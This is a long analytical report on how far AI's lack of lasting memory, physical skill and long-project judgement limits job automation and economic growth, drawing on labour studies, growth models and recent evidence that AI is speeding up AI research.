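Periodic retraining works best for skills that many users need, because their experience adds up to a lot of data. Notes work best for particular facts. Continual learning would matter most for the understanding that an editor has of one programme or an engineer has of one old building's pipes, which is too detailed to write down and too specific to justify retraining a model.

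## What memory of people is worth in a job

An engineer who has looked after one old building for years is worth more to her firm than an equally skilled newcomer. An AI system without lasting memory would always be a newcomer. Economists have tried to measure the difference by studying what happens when experienced people suddenly leave. Replacing a lost worker cost small German firms between eight months' and almost three years' pay, though memory accounts for only part of that. When Swiss doctors sold their practices and little else changed, their patients' health costs rose by about 3% in the first year.

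### What a newcomer doesn't know

Suppose the heating engineer retires and her firm hires a man with the same qualifications and twenty years' experience elsewhere. He can mend any boiler she could. But he doesn't know that the owner wants to hear about expensive repairs before the customer does, that the apprentice is good with electronics but bad on ladders, or which customer can't hear the doorbell. She could tell him all that in an afternoon. Some of her knowledge is tacit, though. She could hear that the school's old pump would fail within a month, but if he asked how she knew, she could only say that it sounded wrong.

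Economists call skills that are useful in only one firm "firm-specific human capital", an idea that goes back to Gary Becker in 1962. People who lose their jobs earn less for years afterwards, which is one sign that such skills matter. But Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024) point out in *How Substitutable Are Workers?* that the lost job may also just have paid unusually well, which would have nothing to do with memory. They therefore looked at how losing a worker affects the firm.

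### When a colleague dies

Jäger and colleagues used German social security records to find about 34,000 firms with fewer than 30 employees in which a worker had died unexpectedly. They compared each with a similar firm that had no death that year. If a firm can easily hire someone just as good, the death won't affect what it pays everyone else, but if newcomers are poor substitutes, the remaining staff become more valuable and the firm will pay more to keep them.

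In the year after a worker died, coworkers' earnings rose by about 0.6%, and they became slightly more likely to stay at the firm. Over five years, their combined extra pay came to about 13% of the dead worker's annual earnings. Jäger and colleagues use a model of how firms set wages to infer that replacing a worker costs between 65% and 278% of a year's salary. The lower figure allows for the possibility that coworkers earned more partly because they worked longer hours. Surveys usually find that firms spend about one month's pay on hiring and training, so if the model is right, most of the cost doesn't appear in recruitment budgets.

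Nobody knows how much of the estimate comes from lost memory. It also covers the search for a suitable person, which an AI model that can already do the work would not require. The best clue is that the lasting effect on coworkers' pay was statistically significant only when the worker who died had been with the firm for more than ten years, as one would expect if knowledge of the firm builds up slowly.

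Lost memory is easier to isolate in the work of inventors. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, followed people who had shared patents with 4,714 American inventors who died at 60 or younger. Eight years after the death, they earned 4% less than similar inventors whose partners had lived, and their patent output, weighted by citations from later patents, was 15% lower. The researchers ruled out disruption at the firm as the cause by also checking coworkers who had never invented anything with the person who died. The loss was greater for pairs who had worked together a lot.

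Jaravel and colleagues found evidence that the value of such pairs came from experience built up over several projects, rather than from a good match at the start. An AI system that forgot its collaborators after each project would never build up that value. Losing one partner reduced the surviving inventors' output by 15%, even though they kept all their other partners, so an inventor whose every partner forgot everything between projects would presumably lose more. However, few jobs depend on such close collaboration.

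### What good records save

Patients who change doctors are a useful comparison because most of their history is on file. Primary care researchers distinguish informational continuity, in which the doctor has the patient's history, from relational continuity, in which the two know and trust each other. An AI system with good notes could supply informational continuity. Relational continuity also supports trust and makes patients more likely to follow advice, according to *Continuity of care and patient-reported experiences in Norwegian general practice*.

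*Continuity in general practice as predictor of mortality* (Sandvik, Hetlevik and colleagues, 2021) examined 4.55 million Norwegians. Those who had been with the same general practitioner for more than 15 years had 28% lower odds of an emergency hospital admission and 25% lower odds of dying in 2018 than those in their first year with one. Norwegian doctors usually pass on a patient's records, so missing files probably don't explain the difference.

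The effect grew steadily with the length of the relationship, which Sandvik and colleagues take as a sign that continuity itself saves lives. That would be a much larger effect than any found in firms, and there is reason to doubt it. Before adjustment, the long-standing patients had four times the odds of dying, because they were much older. Statistical corrections turn this into 25% lower odds, so a small error in them could matter a lot. Other studies measure continuity by the share of visits to one doctor, and Hetlevik, Holmås and Monstad (2021), in *Continuity of care, measurement and association with hospital admission and mortality*, argue that these may overstate its benefits.

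Studies of doctors who leave are more convincing, because the patients didn't choose the change. A study of the American Medicare programme, summarised by the medical publisher NEJM, covered 170,000 patients whose doctor had stopped practising. In the next year, they made 18% fewer primary care visits than similar patients and 6% more visits to specialists. Their visits to urgent care rose by almost 18%, according to Harvard Medical School. The shift towards specialists was strongest when the doctor had worked alone, which means that many of these patients had lost a practice to go to as well as a doctor who knew them.

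In *The impact of physician exits in primary care*, Hjalmarsson, Kaiser and Bischof (2023) separated the two losses by following about 44,000 patients of 652 Swiss doctors who had handed their practice to a successor. The location, staff and insurance contracts stayed the same. In the first year, visits rose by 2.6% and costs by 3.3%, probably because the new doctors were reassessing everyone. Hospital admissions didn't change significantly. By the fifth year, total visits were back to normal, but patients still saw specialists 3.7% more often. The researchers attributed this to the habits of the successors, who were about 15 years younger.

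This study comes closest to testing an AI system that has the files but has never met the client, and the loss was small. The true loss may be larger, because the study included only patients who were alive at the end and so couldn't have detected extra deaths. The new doctors also got to know their patients over time, which an AI system might not do.

### A loss that ends or one that doesn't

Whether a newcomer catches up matters more to an employer than how far behind he starts. Suppose replacing a worker costs R times her annual salary, and an AI system that does the same job costs a fraction c of that salary each year. If the system eventually learns what she knew, the employer breaks even after

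R / (1 − c) years.

The table uses the lowest and highest German estimates for R.

| Yearly cost of the AI system | Break-even at R = 0.65 | Break-even at R = 2.78 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of salary | 9 months | 3 years |
| 50% of salary | 1.3 years | 5.6 years |
| 80% of salary | 3.3 years | 14 years |

A cheap AI system would be worth having even on the highest cost estimate, which is probably too high for AI because it includes the cost of finding a person. A worker's memory protects her job mainly when the system is only slightly cheaper than she is. If the system never catches up, the employer loses money every year because of what it doesn't know, and that loss has to be weighed against the yearly saving. A loss of the size seen in Swiss practices wouldn't exceed the saving, but one of the size seen among inventors might if the system cost nearly as much as a person.

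Forgetting a client also rarely stops a job from getting done. In the O-ring model, it lowers the quality of a step, but not to zero. There are exceptions, such as a negotiator who forgets what she promised last time.

### Patel's argument, step by step

Patel thinks the problem goes much deeper than forgotten customers. His 2025 essay argues roughly as follows:

1. People are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise. Raw intelligence matters less.
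2. Models don't do this, and they lose whatever they pick up in a session when it ends.
3. Users can't make up for it with written instructions, and reinforcement learning would need a specially built practice environment for each small part of a job.
4. Models can therefore do many tasks but can't be employees. If AI progress stopped, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear.

The studies of lost colleagues support the first step, at least for people who have spent a long time in a job or partnership. The Swiss handovers suggest that a skilled stranger with good files can recover much of the context. But Patel means something closer to learning a craft, as his editors did, and no file would have contained what they learned.

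The second and third steps have weakened since 2025, because assistants now carry notes from one session to the next and usually recall a stated fact correctly. Both steps still hold up fairly well for skills. The fourth step doesn't quite follow from the others. One experienced editor who remembers what the audience likes might direct five AI systems that don't, and then the need for memory would save one job in six. The 25% figure was also a guess about what would happen if AI progress stopped, which it didn't. Patel offered it in reply to Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher who thought white-collar work would be automated within five years even if progress stopped.

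In the same essay, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar role. He now expects much faster progress. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. The speed of AI's advance in mathematics impressed him. He argues that AI research resembles the parts of mathematics where AI does best, because a computer can check whether a new method improves a model. He also argues that AI is already speeding up this research.

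In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, published eleven days later, Patel (2026) still holds that models are less productive because they can't learn. GPT-6 can solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics, he says, but "it can't be my video editor". He now expects this limitation to end sooner, because he thinks automated researchers will make as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and that the systems they produce will be capable in the general way people are.

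The first three steps still hold, but the conclusion now holds only until a predicted date. Whether that date is right depends partly on whether researchers can measure the missing ability. Patel suggests timing how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen. Cindy Wu, one of his critics, replied that defining a good measure is most of the work. Her objection seems especially strong for memory of people, because a game gives a score within minutes, while it may take a year to find out whether a client has come to trust an adviser.

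### An employee who can be copied

An AI system also has advantages that no amount of experience would give the engineer. It can read every invoice and email the firm has kept. It doesn't retire and take forty customers' histories with it. Its copies can pool what they learn. If an engineer meets a rare fault once in ten years, a thousand copies doing her job would together meet it about twice a week.

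Customer service already shows a modest version of this. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of research, describes a study of 5,179 support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant. The assistant's suggestions led weaker agents to communicate more like the best ones. Overall, agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues an hour, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Much of what good agents do is tacit, but the company can record their conversations, so software can learn it without anyone explaining it.

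The best agents gained little, as one would expect if the assistant was mostly passing on what they already did. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports an experiment in Alibaba's customer service in which agents with AI replied faster and got better customer ratings, but the tool could disrupt how top performers worked. If the best agents stop developing their own methods, the software will eventually have no new ones to copy.

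Most trades record much less of their work than call centres do. Nobody records what the engineer hears from the pump or what a customer tells her on the doorstep. Some leading Japanese companies have begun to use generative AI to draw such knowledge out of experienced staff, but *Tacit Knowledge Management with Generative AI* (2026) finds that systematic models for doing this are still lacking. Staff may also be reluctant to help if they suspect that the system will replace them.

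Privacy also limits pooling. A customer who tells the engineer that he'll be in hospital next week and that the key is under the flowerpot wouldn't want a thousand copies to have that information. Nor would a firm want its supplier's model to pass information about the firm's clients to a competitor. Copies can share what they learn about boilers much more freely than what they learn about people. Sharing what they learn about people is also less useful, because copies that have never dealt with a particular customer have no information about him to share.

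People tell more to someone they trust, so trust affects what there is to remember. Some will confide in a machine more readily than in a neighbour, and others won't talk to a machine at all. Clients can also lose the AI system they are used to, because its developer will replace the model with a newer one, which gets the same notes but may handle them differently. Something close to this happened to the Swiss patients, who coped well.

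### Jobs made of conversation

Call centres are a good place to study how AI affects jobs that consist of talking to people. The work takes little physical skill. It also takes little personal memory of callers, because their histories are on file and few agents stay long enough to build up their own. In Japan, more than 30% of call centre staff leave within a year, compared with about 14% across all industries, according to FACTA's *全国3位のコールセンター集積地／札幌は「AI雇用消滅」の近未来予想* (2026). At that rate, half would be gone in two years. If memory of people were the main thing protecting conversational jobs from AI, call centre jobs should be disappearing quickly.

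Call centre jobs are disappearing slowly. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts worldwide headcount 5.3% below its peak of December 2023. Headcount has fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, and the latest fall was the steepest. Before that, it had not fallen year on year in any quarter since 2009. The decline began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call centre employment used to move in step with other office work, but since the release of ChatGPT it has stalled or fallen while other office work has kept growing. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that AI is part of the cause.

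The Philippines, which has more call centre workers than any other country, doesn't fit this pattern. Its contact centres and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, an increase of 3.7%, bringing the total to 1.68 million. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, quotes the economist Torsten Slok, who thinks AI has made service cheaper and companies are buying more of it. They may also just be moving work to where wages are lower. By Rogelberg's figures, a call centre worker earns about $2,866 a month in the United States and between $243 and $1,948 in the Philippines. The Straits Times adds that AI's effect can't be determined from the total, because the industry might have hired even more people without AI.

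Staff numbers may also have fallen by less than the share of work AI has taken over. If every agent had become 15% more productive, 5.3% fewer agents could handle about 9% more work. The actual increase is probably smaller, because not every call centre uses such tools.

Even so, something other than memory must be keeping most of these people employed. It could be the difficult calls that are left when software handles the easy ones, the authority to grant refunds, or the time large companies take to change their systems. Individual companies can change much faster than the industry as a whole. Salesforce, an American software company, said in September 2025 that it had cut 4,000 customer service jobs. But call centres are a poor guide to jobs in which one person deals with the same client for years, such as family doctor or heating engineer, because AI could replace call centre workers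 without having learned to do those jobs.

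## How fast the economy could grow while the limits last

Even if some tasks always need people, the economy could grow very fast while machines take over the others. Suppose machines took over three quarters of the tasks that people do now, and everyone moved to the remaining quarter. At σ = 0.3, output would rise about 7.25-fold. That would mean growth of 22% a year if the change took ten years, or 7% a year if it took thirty. Forecasts of growth with AI range from barely above 2% a year to more than 30%, mostly because forecasters disagree about how quickly machines will take over tasks.

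### From the size of a gain to its speed

The 7.25 comes from the formula for an economy in which all displaced workers find other work, (1/(1−s))^(1/(1−σ)), with s = 0.75. A total gain of G over T years means average annual growth of

G^(1/T) − 1.

The table shows the growth that would come from automating three quarters of tasks.

| σ | Displaced workers | Total gain | Over 10 years | Over 20 years | Over 30 years |
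|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | stay idle | 1.8-fold | 6% | 3% | 2% |
| 0.3 | move | 7.25-fold | 22% | 10% | 7% |
| 0.5 | stay idle | 4-fold | 15% | 7% | 5% |
| 0.5 | move | 16-fold | 32% | 15% | 10% |

These figures assume that the economy can build as many machines as the automated tasks need. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if machines only ever added nine times as much work as people already put into each task, output could rise at most tenfold, even with every task automated. In 2023 they estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million simulated workers.

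If machines took over 7.5% of the original tasks every year for ten years, growth would rise from 12% in the first year to 45% in the last, because each batch would be a larger fraction of the tasks people still did. Growth in the last two years would count as explosive by Erdil and Besiroglu's definition, although the ten-year average would not.

For speed, then, the important number is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Call it x. In Jones and Tonetti's equations, automation adds roughly

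x/(1−σ)

to annual growth, as long as x is small and workers move. At σ = 0.3 that is about 1.4 times x. They put x at 1.7% a year for American private business. Automating three quarters of the remaining tasks in thirty years would require 4.5% a year, and doing it in ten would require 13%. Growth of 30% a year from automation alone would require 17%, ten times the past pace.

Raising σ from 0.2 to 0.5 increases growth by 60% under this rule, so σ matters less for speed than the dispute about it suggests. It matters much more if displaced workers stay idle, because the multiplier is then σ/(1−σ), which quadruples over the same range.

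### If only cognitive work becomes cheap

As long as robots can't do most physical jobs, machines can take over only cognitive work, which is about a third of the economy. At σ = 0.3, unlimited cognitive work would raise output by 19% to 78%, depending on how many displaced workers find other jobs. Spread over ten years, that is 2% to 6% a year. Even at σ = 0.75, with all displaced workers finding other jobs, output would grow to five times its current level, or 18% a year over the decade. By these formulas, cognitive work alone could not sustain 30% annual growth for a decade.

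AI could bring a few years of very fast growth even while these limits last. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, models three scenarios for the United States up to 2030. All three set σ at 0.5 and leave out rapid progress in robotics. AI makes GDP in 2030 1.6% higher than it would otherwise have been in the modest scenario, 8.3% higher in the substantial one, and 32% higher in the extreme one, where growth reaches 15% a year by 2030. The paper does not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

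In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and the gain is 32%. For half of cognitive work, the static formulas give a gain of 20% if displaced workers stay idle and 44% if they all move to new jobs. The scenario's gain falls between the two, as one would expect when people have to search for new jobs. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Pay in cognitive occupations is 11.5% lower than it would be without AI, while pay in all other occupations, such as construction and electrical work, is 34% higher.

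The bottleneck that causes that gap in pay would probably also end the burst of growth. At σ = 0.5, unlimited cognitive work would raise output by a total of 50% to 125%. At 15% growth a year, output would reach that limit in three to six years. After that, growth would depend on how fast machines took over physical work.

### Jones and Tonetti's two futures

Jones and Tonetti calculate the pace of automation instead of assuming it. In their model, the economy spends a fixed share of its output on research. New ideas improve machines faster than they improve people, so firms automate more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. Two things slow this loop. Ideas get harder to find, with each doubling of the stock of ideas cutting the yield of a dollar of research to a quarter of what it was. Tasks also differ in how well they suit machines, and firms automate the most suitable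 ones first.

The two versions of the simulation differ in how fast machines improve. In the first, AI continues the pattern of American private business since 1950, in which machines have improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant.

In the second version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points a year. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and reaches 9.6% in 2040. In the equations, growth then keeps speeding up until income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In a real economy, something the equations leave out, such as land or energy, would prevent this.

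The dates in the fast version are already too early because it starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual trend. It is better read as showing that an economy improving at the computer industry's pace would need about 40 years to automate away its weak links. Jones and Tonetti calculate that growth would explode in 23 years under a simpler equation with equally strong feedback, and they attribute the extra time to the weak links.

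The results have changed between versions. In the fast case, growth in 2040 reaches 9.6% in that draft of the paper and 13% on slides that Jones showed a month later, in May 2026. The slow case has changed less. Its gain in income by 2060 was 19% on Jones's February slides, 13% in the March paper and 15% on the May slides.

The slow case is also less settled than it looks. Jones and Tonetti sum up the strength of the loop in one number, Φ (phi). If Φ is 1 or more, growth explodes. If it is lower, growth eventually settles at

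Φ × n/(1 − Φ),

where n is population growth, which they set at 1% a year. The slow case has a Φ of 0.95, so even "business as usual" is heading for growth of 19% a year, though it would take far longer than a century to get there. With a Φ of 0.90 the final rate would be 9%, and with 0.97 it would be 32%. Nobody can measure Φ that precisely, especially since the estimate relies on ChatGPT's account of past automation. The forecast for the next fifty years is much sturdier than the one for the distant future, because growth near the threshold changes so slowly.

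### Why a permanent limit stays hidden for decades

Jones and Tonetti run each version three times: once with 3% of tasks always needing people, once with machines eventually doing everything, and once with the human share shrinking towards zero without ever reaching it. With a permanent 3%, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people themselves improve, while full automation makes growth explode. Yet in the slow version, nobody could tell the three paths apart for the next 75 years.

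The last few tasks make no difference until machines have taken over nearly all the others. By Jones and Tonetti's count, people still did 19% of tasks in 2023. Cutting that to 10% would raise output about 2.5-fold, whether or not machines could ever do the last 3%. If the human share fell by 1.7% a year, it would not reach 3% until about 2130. At 4% a year, the starting rate in the computer version, it would get there in the late 2060s, or somewhat sooner if automation sped up. Only then would a permanent limit hold back growth, by ruling out the almost fivefold further gain in output from cutting the share to 1%.

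So the pace of growth would not show whether the remaining limits were temporary or permanent, even if growth accelerated for decades.

### Similar equations, faster growth

Erdil and Besiroglu use nearly the same formula as Jones and Tonetti but find a much larger effect. With σ at 0.5 and 10% of tasks left to people, output rises a hundredfold. Even that increase would average 30% growth a year only if it happened within about 17 years, and over 40 years it would average 12%.

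They expect automation to be quicker than that because the computing power used for AI has been growing fast. They find that full automation could plausibly need up to about ten billion times the training computation at which AI starts to affect the economy noticeably. They think the transition would take 30 to 40 years at the slowest. They name general-purpose robotics as the most plausible reason for a longer delay and call this one of the more compelling objections, but still consider it unlikely to prevent explosive growth.

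Their other reply is that growth would come late but very fast. If machines took over an equal number of tasks each year, each batch would remove a larger share of the remaining bottleneck, the tasks people still do. However, Jones and Tonetti's figures suggest that automation has slowed as fewer tasks remained. Machines did 33% of tasks in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023, so in each period they took over roughly a third of what people still did. That pattern produces steady growth without a surge. AI could break the pattern, but the equations alone don't imply a surge.

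The two pairs of researchers agree when they use similar numbers. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that explosive growth might well not happen if people still did 25% of tasks and σ were about one third, though they regard both numbers as pessimistic. With those numbers, the formula gives an eightfold gain, or 23% a year over a decade. Jones and Tonetti's σ is slightly lower.

A different approach is to model where automation comes from. In *GATE* (2025), the research group Epoch AI treats computing power as the source. Investment buys chips and better software, which let AI do more kinds of task and supply more "digital workers" for each one. The output of task i is

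T_i = L_i + N_i,

where L_i is the number of people doing it and N_i the number of digital workers, which is zero until AI can do the task. Extra output then pays for more computing power.

Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth in this model can pass 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. For growth to pass 30%, AI has to automate roughly 50% to 70% of tasks. They then made the model more pessimistic by assuming that developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how much AI will be able to automate, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. Growth was still 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks, and it became explosive around full automation.

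Part of the difference from Jones and Tonetti is σ, which is about 0.6 in GATE. At that value, automating 30% of tasks multiplies the economy's labour by about 2.5 if workers move to the remaining tasks, compared with 1.7 at σ = 0.3. GATE also lets machines and buildings make up for scarce labour more easily. But neither difference would give growth above 20% if the first 30% of tasks took thirty years to automate. GATE's rapid growth comes mostly from investment. Its planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, roughly a quarter of world output, at a time when a $500 billion commitment was considered enormous. Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain the gap between modelled and actual investment, and they call the model's default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

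Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* acknowledges that the model lets AI without a body replace people at every task, although many tasks would require robots. GATE therefore can't be used to test whether poor physical skill would prevent explosive growth. Its results are more useful against the claim that a low σ is enough to rule out fast growth.

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, accepts much of Jones's framework but still expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. He attributes almost all of their disagreement to when robots will match people at general labour. He expects this around 2030, while Jones's slow case puts it in the 2040s or later. He thinks robot software now mainly needs more data and computing power, and that the rapid growth in the length of tasks AI can complete on a computer will extend to physical tasks.

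The evidence for that last step is weak, given how far METR's estimate for making coffee lagged behind its estimates for programming. Even with a capable robot, growth of 30% a year would require automating 19% of the remaining human tasks every year if σ is 0.2, the value McCluskey attributes to Jones. Factories would have to build hundreds of millions of robots to do that, so his forecast depends on manufacturing as much as on AI.

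| Forecast | Growth | σ | Pace of automation | Displaced workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, slow | 2.5% in 2075 | 0.3 | as in private business since 1950 | move |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast | 9.6% in 2040 | 0.3 | as in the computer industry | move |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 15% in 2030 | 0.5 | almost half of cognitive work by 2030 | search for new jobs |
| Potlogea and Ho, default | over 20% at 30% of tasks | 0.6 | driven by huge investment | move |
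| Potlogea and Ho, pessimistic | 12% at 40% of tasks | 0.6 | driven by somewhat lower investment | stay idle |
| Bayesian Investor | at least 30% by 2040 | of little importance | general-purpose robots around 2030 | not specified |

Jones gets growth below 3% for decades in his work with Tonetti, but 15% within four years in his work with Korinek. His σ rose from 0.3 to 0.5 between the two, which by the rule above accounts for a factor of only 1.4. The rest of the difference comes from assuming a different pace of automation. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) also describes work by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

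### A billion little bottlenecks

In 2023, Clancy and Besiroglu debated whether AI would bring explosive growth if it could do most or all of the tasks people do. Besiroglu put the chance at 65%. Clancy put it at 10% to 20%, and expected any explosive growth to be near the bottom of the explosive range.

Clancy began with a simple model of invention in which new technology requires a long list of tasks. Inventors can't skip any of them, and each takes 1% more work every year because ideas get harder to find. If machines take over 1% of the tasks each year, the people they free can do the extra work on the rest, and progress continues at a steady pace, much as it did throughout the twentieth century. Growth would become explosive only if machines took over tasks much faster, or took over all of them.

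Besiroglu replied that this understates what partial automation can do. Even if people kept a quarter of all tasks, he argued, output could rise tenfold to a hundredfold. The formula for workers who move gives that range if σ is between 0.4 and 0.7. Clancy's model, in which nothing can make up for a missing task, puts σ at zero, which would make the gain only fourfold. Besiroglu said that to rule out explosive growth, Clancy would have to show that AI could never do a large share of tasks, or that automation would take something like a century.

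Besiroglu also thought that the high price of scarce work would attract efforts to automate it. If thinking became cheap and manufacturing did not, investors would put their money and a vast supply of AI researchers into automating factories. Removing the last bottleneck could then cause a sudden burst of growth. For example, a heating firm with unlimited AI for diagnosis, ordering and invoicing, but only one engineer to do the repairs, would leave most of that AI idle. A robot that could do repairs would let the firm use all of it at once.

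Clancy answered that the incentive to automate scarce work is not new. Wages rose throughout the twentieth century, spending on research grew, and automation freed many people to work on the remaining problems, yet growth did not speed up. Besiroglu thought AI would be different because earlier machines each automated a small part of production and required expensive changes elsewhere. A general AI system could take over many tasks at once, and developers could improve it by adding computing power, which is much easier to increase than the number of engineers.

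Clancy mainly argued that "a billion little bottlenecks" would keep slowing AI down. Robots might have to learn some trades at the speed of a human apprentice, because nobody has recorded the data they need. Crops need time to grow, and medical trials have to wait for diseases to progress. People may want human teachers and judges, and many professions require a licence. Some uses of AI would also cancel each other out, as when rival companies use it to advertise against each other.

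Besiroglu addressed several of these. He argued that engineers could test dozens of rocket designs at once instead of one a year, and that better simulations could replace some tests. He thought regulation might slow AI, but that the enormous profits at stake would push governments to relax it. A scarce material would hold back growth only if it were vital, had no substitute, and stayed scarce despite great efforts to produce more. In their review, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that energy and land leave room for output to grow about a hundredfold, which would permit explosive growth if the transition took 20 years or less.

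Clancy did not claim that any one of his obstacles would be enough to prevent explosive growth. Because the obstacles are related, multiplying the chances of clearing each one would understate the chance of clearing them all, and Erdil and Besiroglu warn against doing so for this reason. If there were twenty independent obstacles, each with a 90% chance of being cleared in time, the chance of clearing them all would be only 12%. But a robot that could handle unfamiliar objects would remove many of Clancy's obstacles at once, and a higher σ would make all of them matter less. Clancy's stronger point is that, because of the Baumol effect, industries without obstacles can boom without adding much to total growth.

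How suddenly growth would speed up after AI overcame its last bottleneck depends on what that bottleneck was. If AI lacked only memory of customers or judgement on long projects, a software update could supply it to millions of AI agents within days. But if the missing ability were skill with physical objects, growth could speed up only as fast as factories could build robots. Besiroglu's argument therefore works better for memory and long projects than for physical skill, which is probably the most important of the three limits.

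By the end of the debate, Besiroglu thought anything from 25% to 75% was a reasonable estimate. Clancy still doubted that economic models could say much about conditions so far outside experience. He proposed meeting again when income per person had tripled, which would take 55 years at 2% annual growth and six years at 20%.

### Ordinary growth so far

In August 2026, the Conversable Economist blog reported still no break from the long-run American growth rate of 2% a year. Korinek and colleagues wrote in September that AI had so far had relatively small effects on the labour market, even though people were using it far more. They thought this could mean either that AI's effects will stay small or that the economy is at the very beginning of a much larger change.

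Today's ordinary growth is evidence against some forecasts. GATE's default of 23% growth in 2027 would require an unprecedented leap, and the economy didn't start growing at the computer industry's pace in 2020. But the outcomes in Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios differ almost entirely after 2027. So an economy on its way to 15% growth in 2030 could look much like today's.

A small acceleration would also be hard to recognise. If AI took over an extra 1% of the remaining human tasks in a year, growth would rise by about 1.4 percentage points under the rule above, with σ = 0.3. Growth often varies by that much from one year to the next for other reasons. Several such years in a row would be harder to attribute to those other reasons.

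Most economists expect AI to have moderate effects on growth, but they don't rule out much larger ones. In a survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave a 47% chance that the world in 2030 would best match a scenario of moderate AI progress, which includes AI that can run partly autonomous research laboratories. They gave a 14% chance to exceptionally rapid progress, which they thought could greatly increase growth. In an earlier survey that Clancy and Besiroglu cite, only 20% of economic experts expected AI to affect growth over the following decade more than the internet had, but 61% were uncertain.

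Published estimates vary even more widely. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, and Aghion and Bunel, who expect 0.7 points. In a simulation by Korinek and Suh, listed in *Forecasts of AI Growth Extended* (Cunningham 2025), machines take over all work within 20 years, growth rises to about 18% a year, and wages collapse. Acemoglu's figure is for AI that does a limited set of tasks somewhat more cheaply, while Korinek and Suh's is for AI that does everything, so both could be right for the technology they are based on.

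The American public expects a larger effect from AI than Acemoglu does. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults when AI would be able to do various cognitive tasks, how widely people would use it and how much it would raise productivity. In their model, the median answers make GDP about 8% higher in 2030 than it would be without AI. That would be a large effect for a single technology in so few years, but it would add only about two percentage points a year to growth.

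## Whether AI research could remove the limits

Poor physical skill, weak judgement on long projects and unreliable memory are research problems, and AI now does a growing share of AI research. If AI solved them within a few years, growth forecasts based on today's limits would be of little use. For that to happen, AI has to speed up AI research, the speed-up has to extend to these problems, and the solutions have to spread quickly through the economy. There is fairly good evidence that AI research has sped up, at least where a computer can score the results. It is much less clear that this will soon give robots skilled hands, and even if it did, factories would still have to build the robots.

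### A doubled pace at Anthropic

From mid-August to late October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's main finding that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

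The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had some reason to look fast because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. But METR takes no payment for such work, and it thought Anthropic's own public risk report had understated the acceleration.

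A doubling of progress would mean that AI is helping researchers far more than twofold, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Models improve because developers train them with more computing power and because researchers find methods that get more out of it. Suppose better methods used to account for a fraction f of progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, doubling the total requires methods to improve

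1 + 1/f

times as fast. That is three times if methods accounted for half of progress, and 2.5 times if they accounted for two thirds. Finding methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and σ between them is 1, tripling the rate of discovery with the same experiments takes nine times as much work. Ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra's rough estimate is that AI now makes researchers about ten times as fast.

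Anthropic's staff estimate that their work has sped up about 12 times, which fits surprisingly well. But people often misjudge how much a tool helps them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code in spring 2026 as before, and calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". A twelvefold productivity gain a few months later would therefore be a very large jump.

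### A faster fall in pretraining loss

Pretraining loss provides a different kind of evidence. It measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before any reinforcement learning, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of this loss for 13 models, all measured on text from OpenAI's own code, and argued that tracking it is key to understanding advances in AI. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times as fast.

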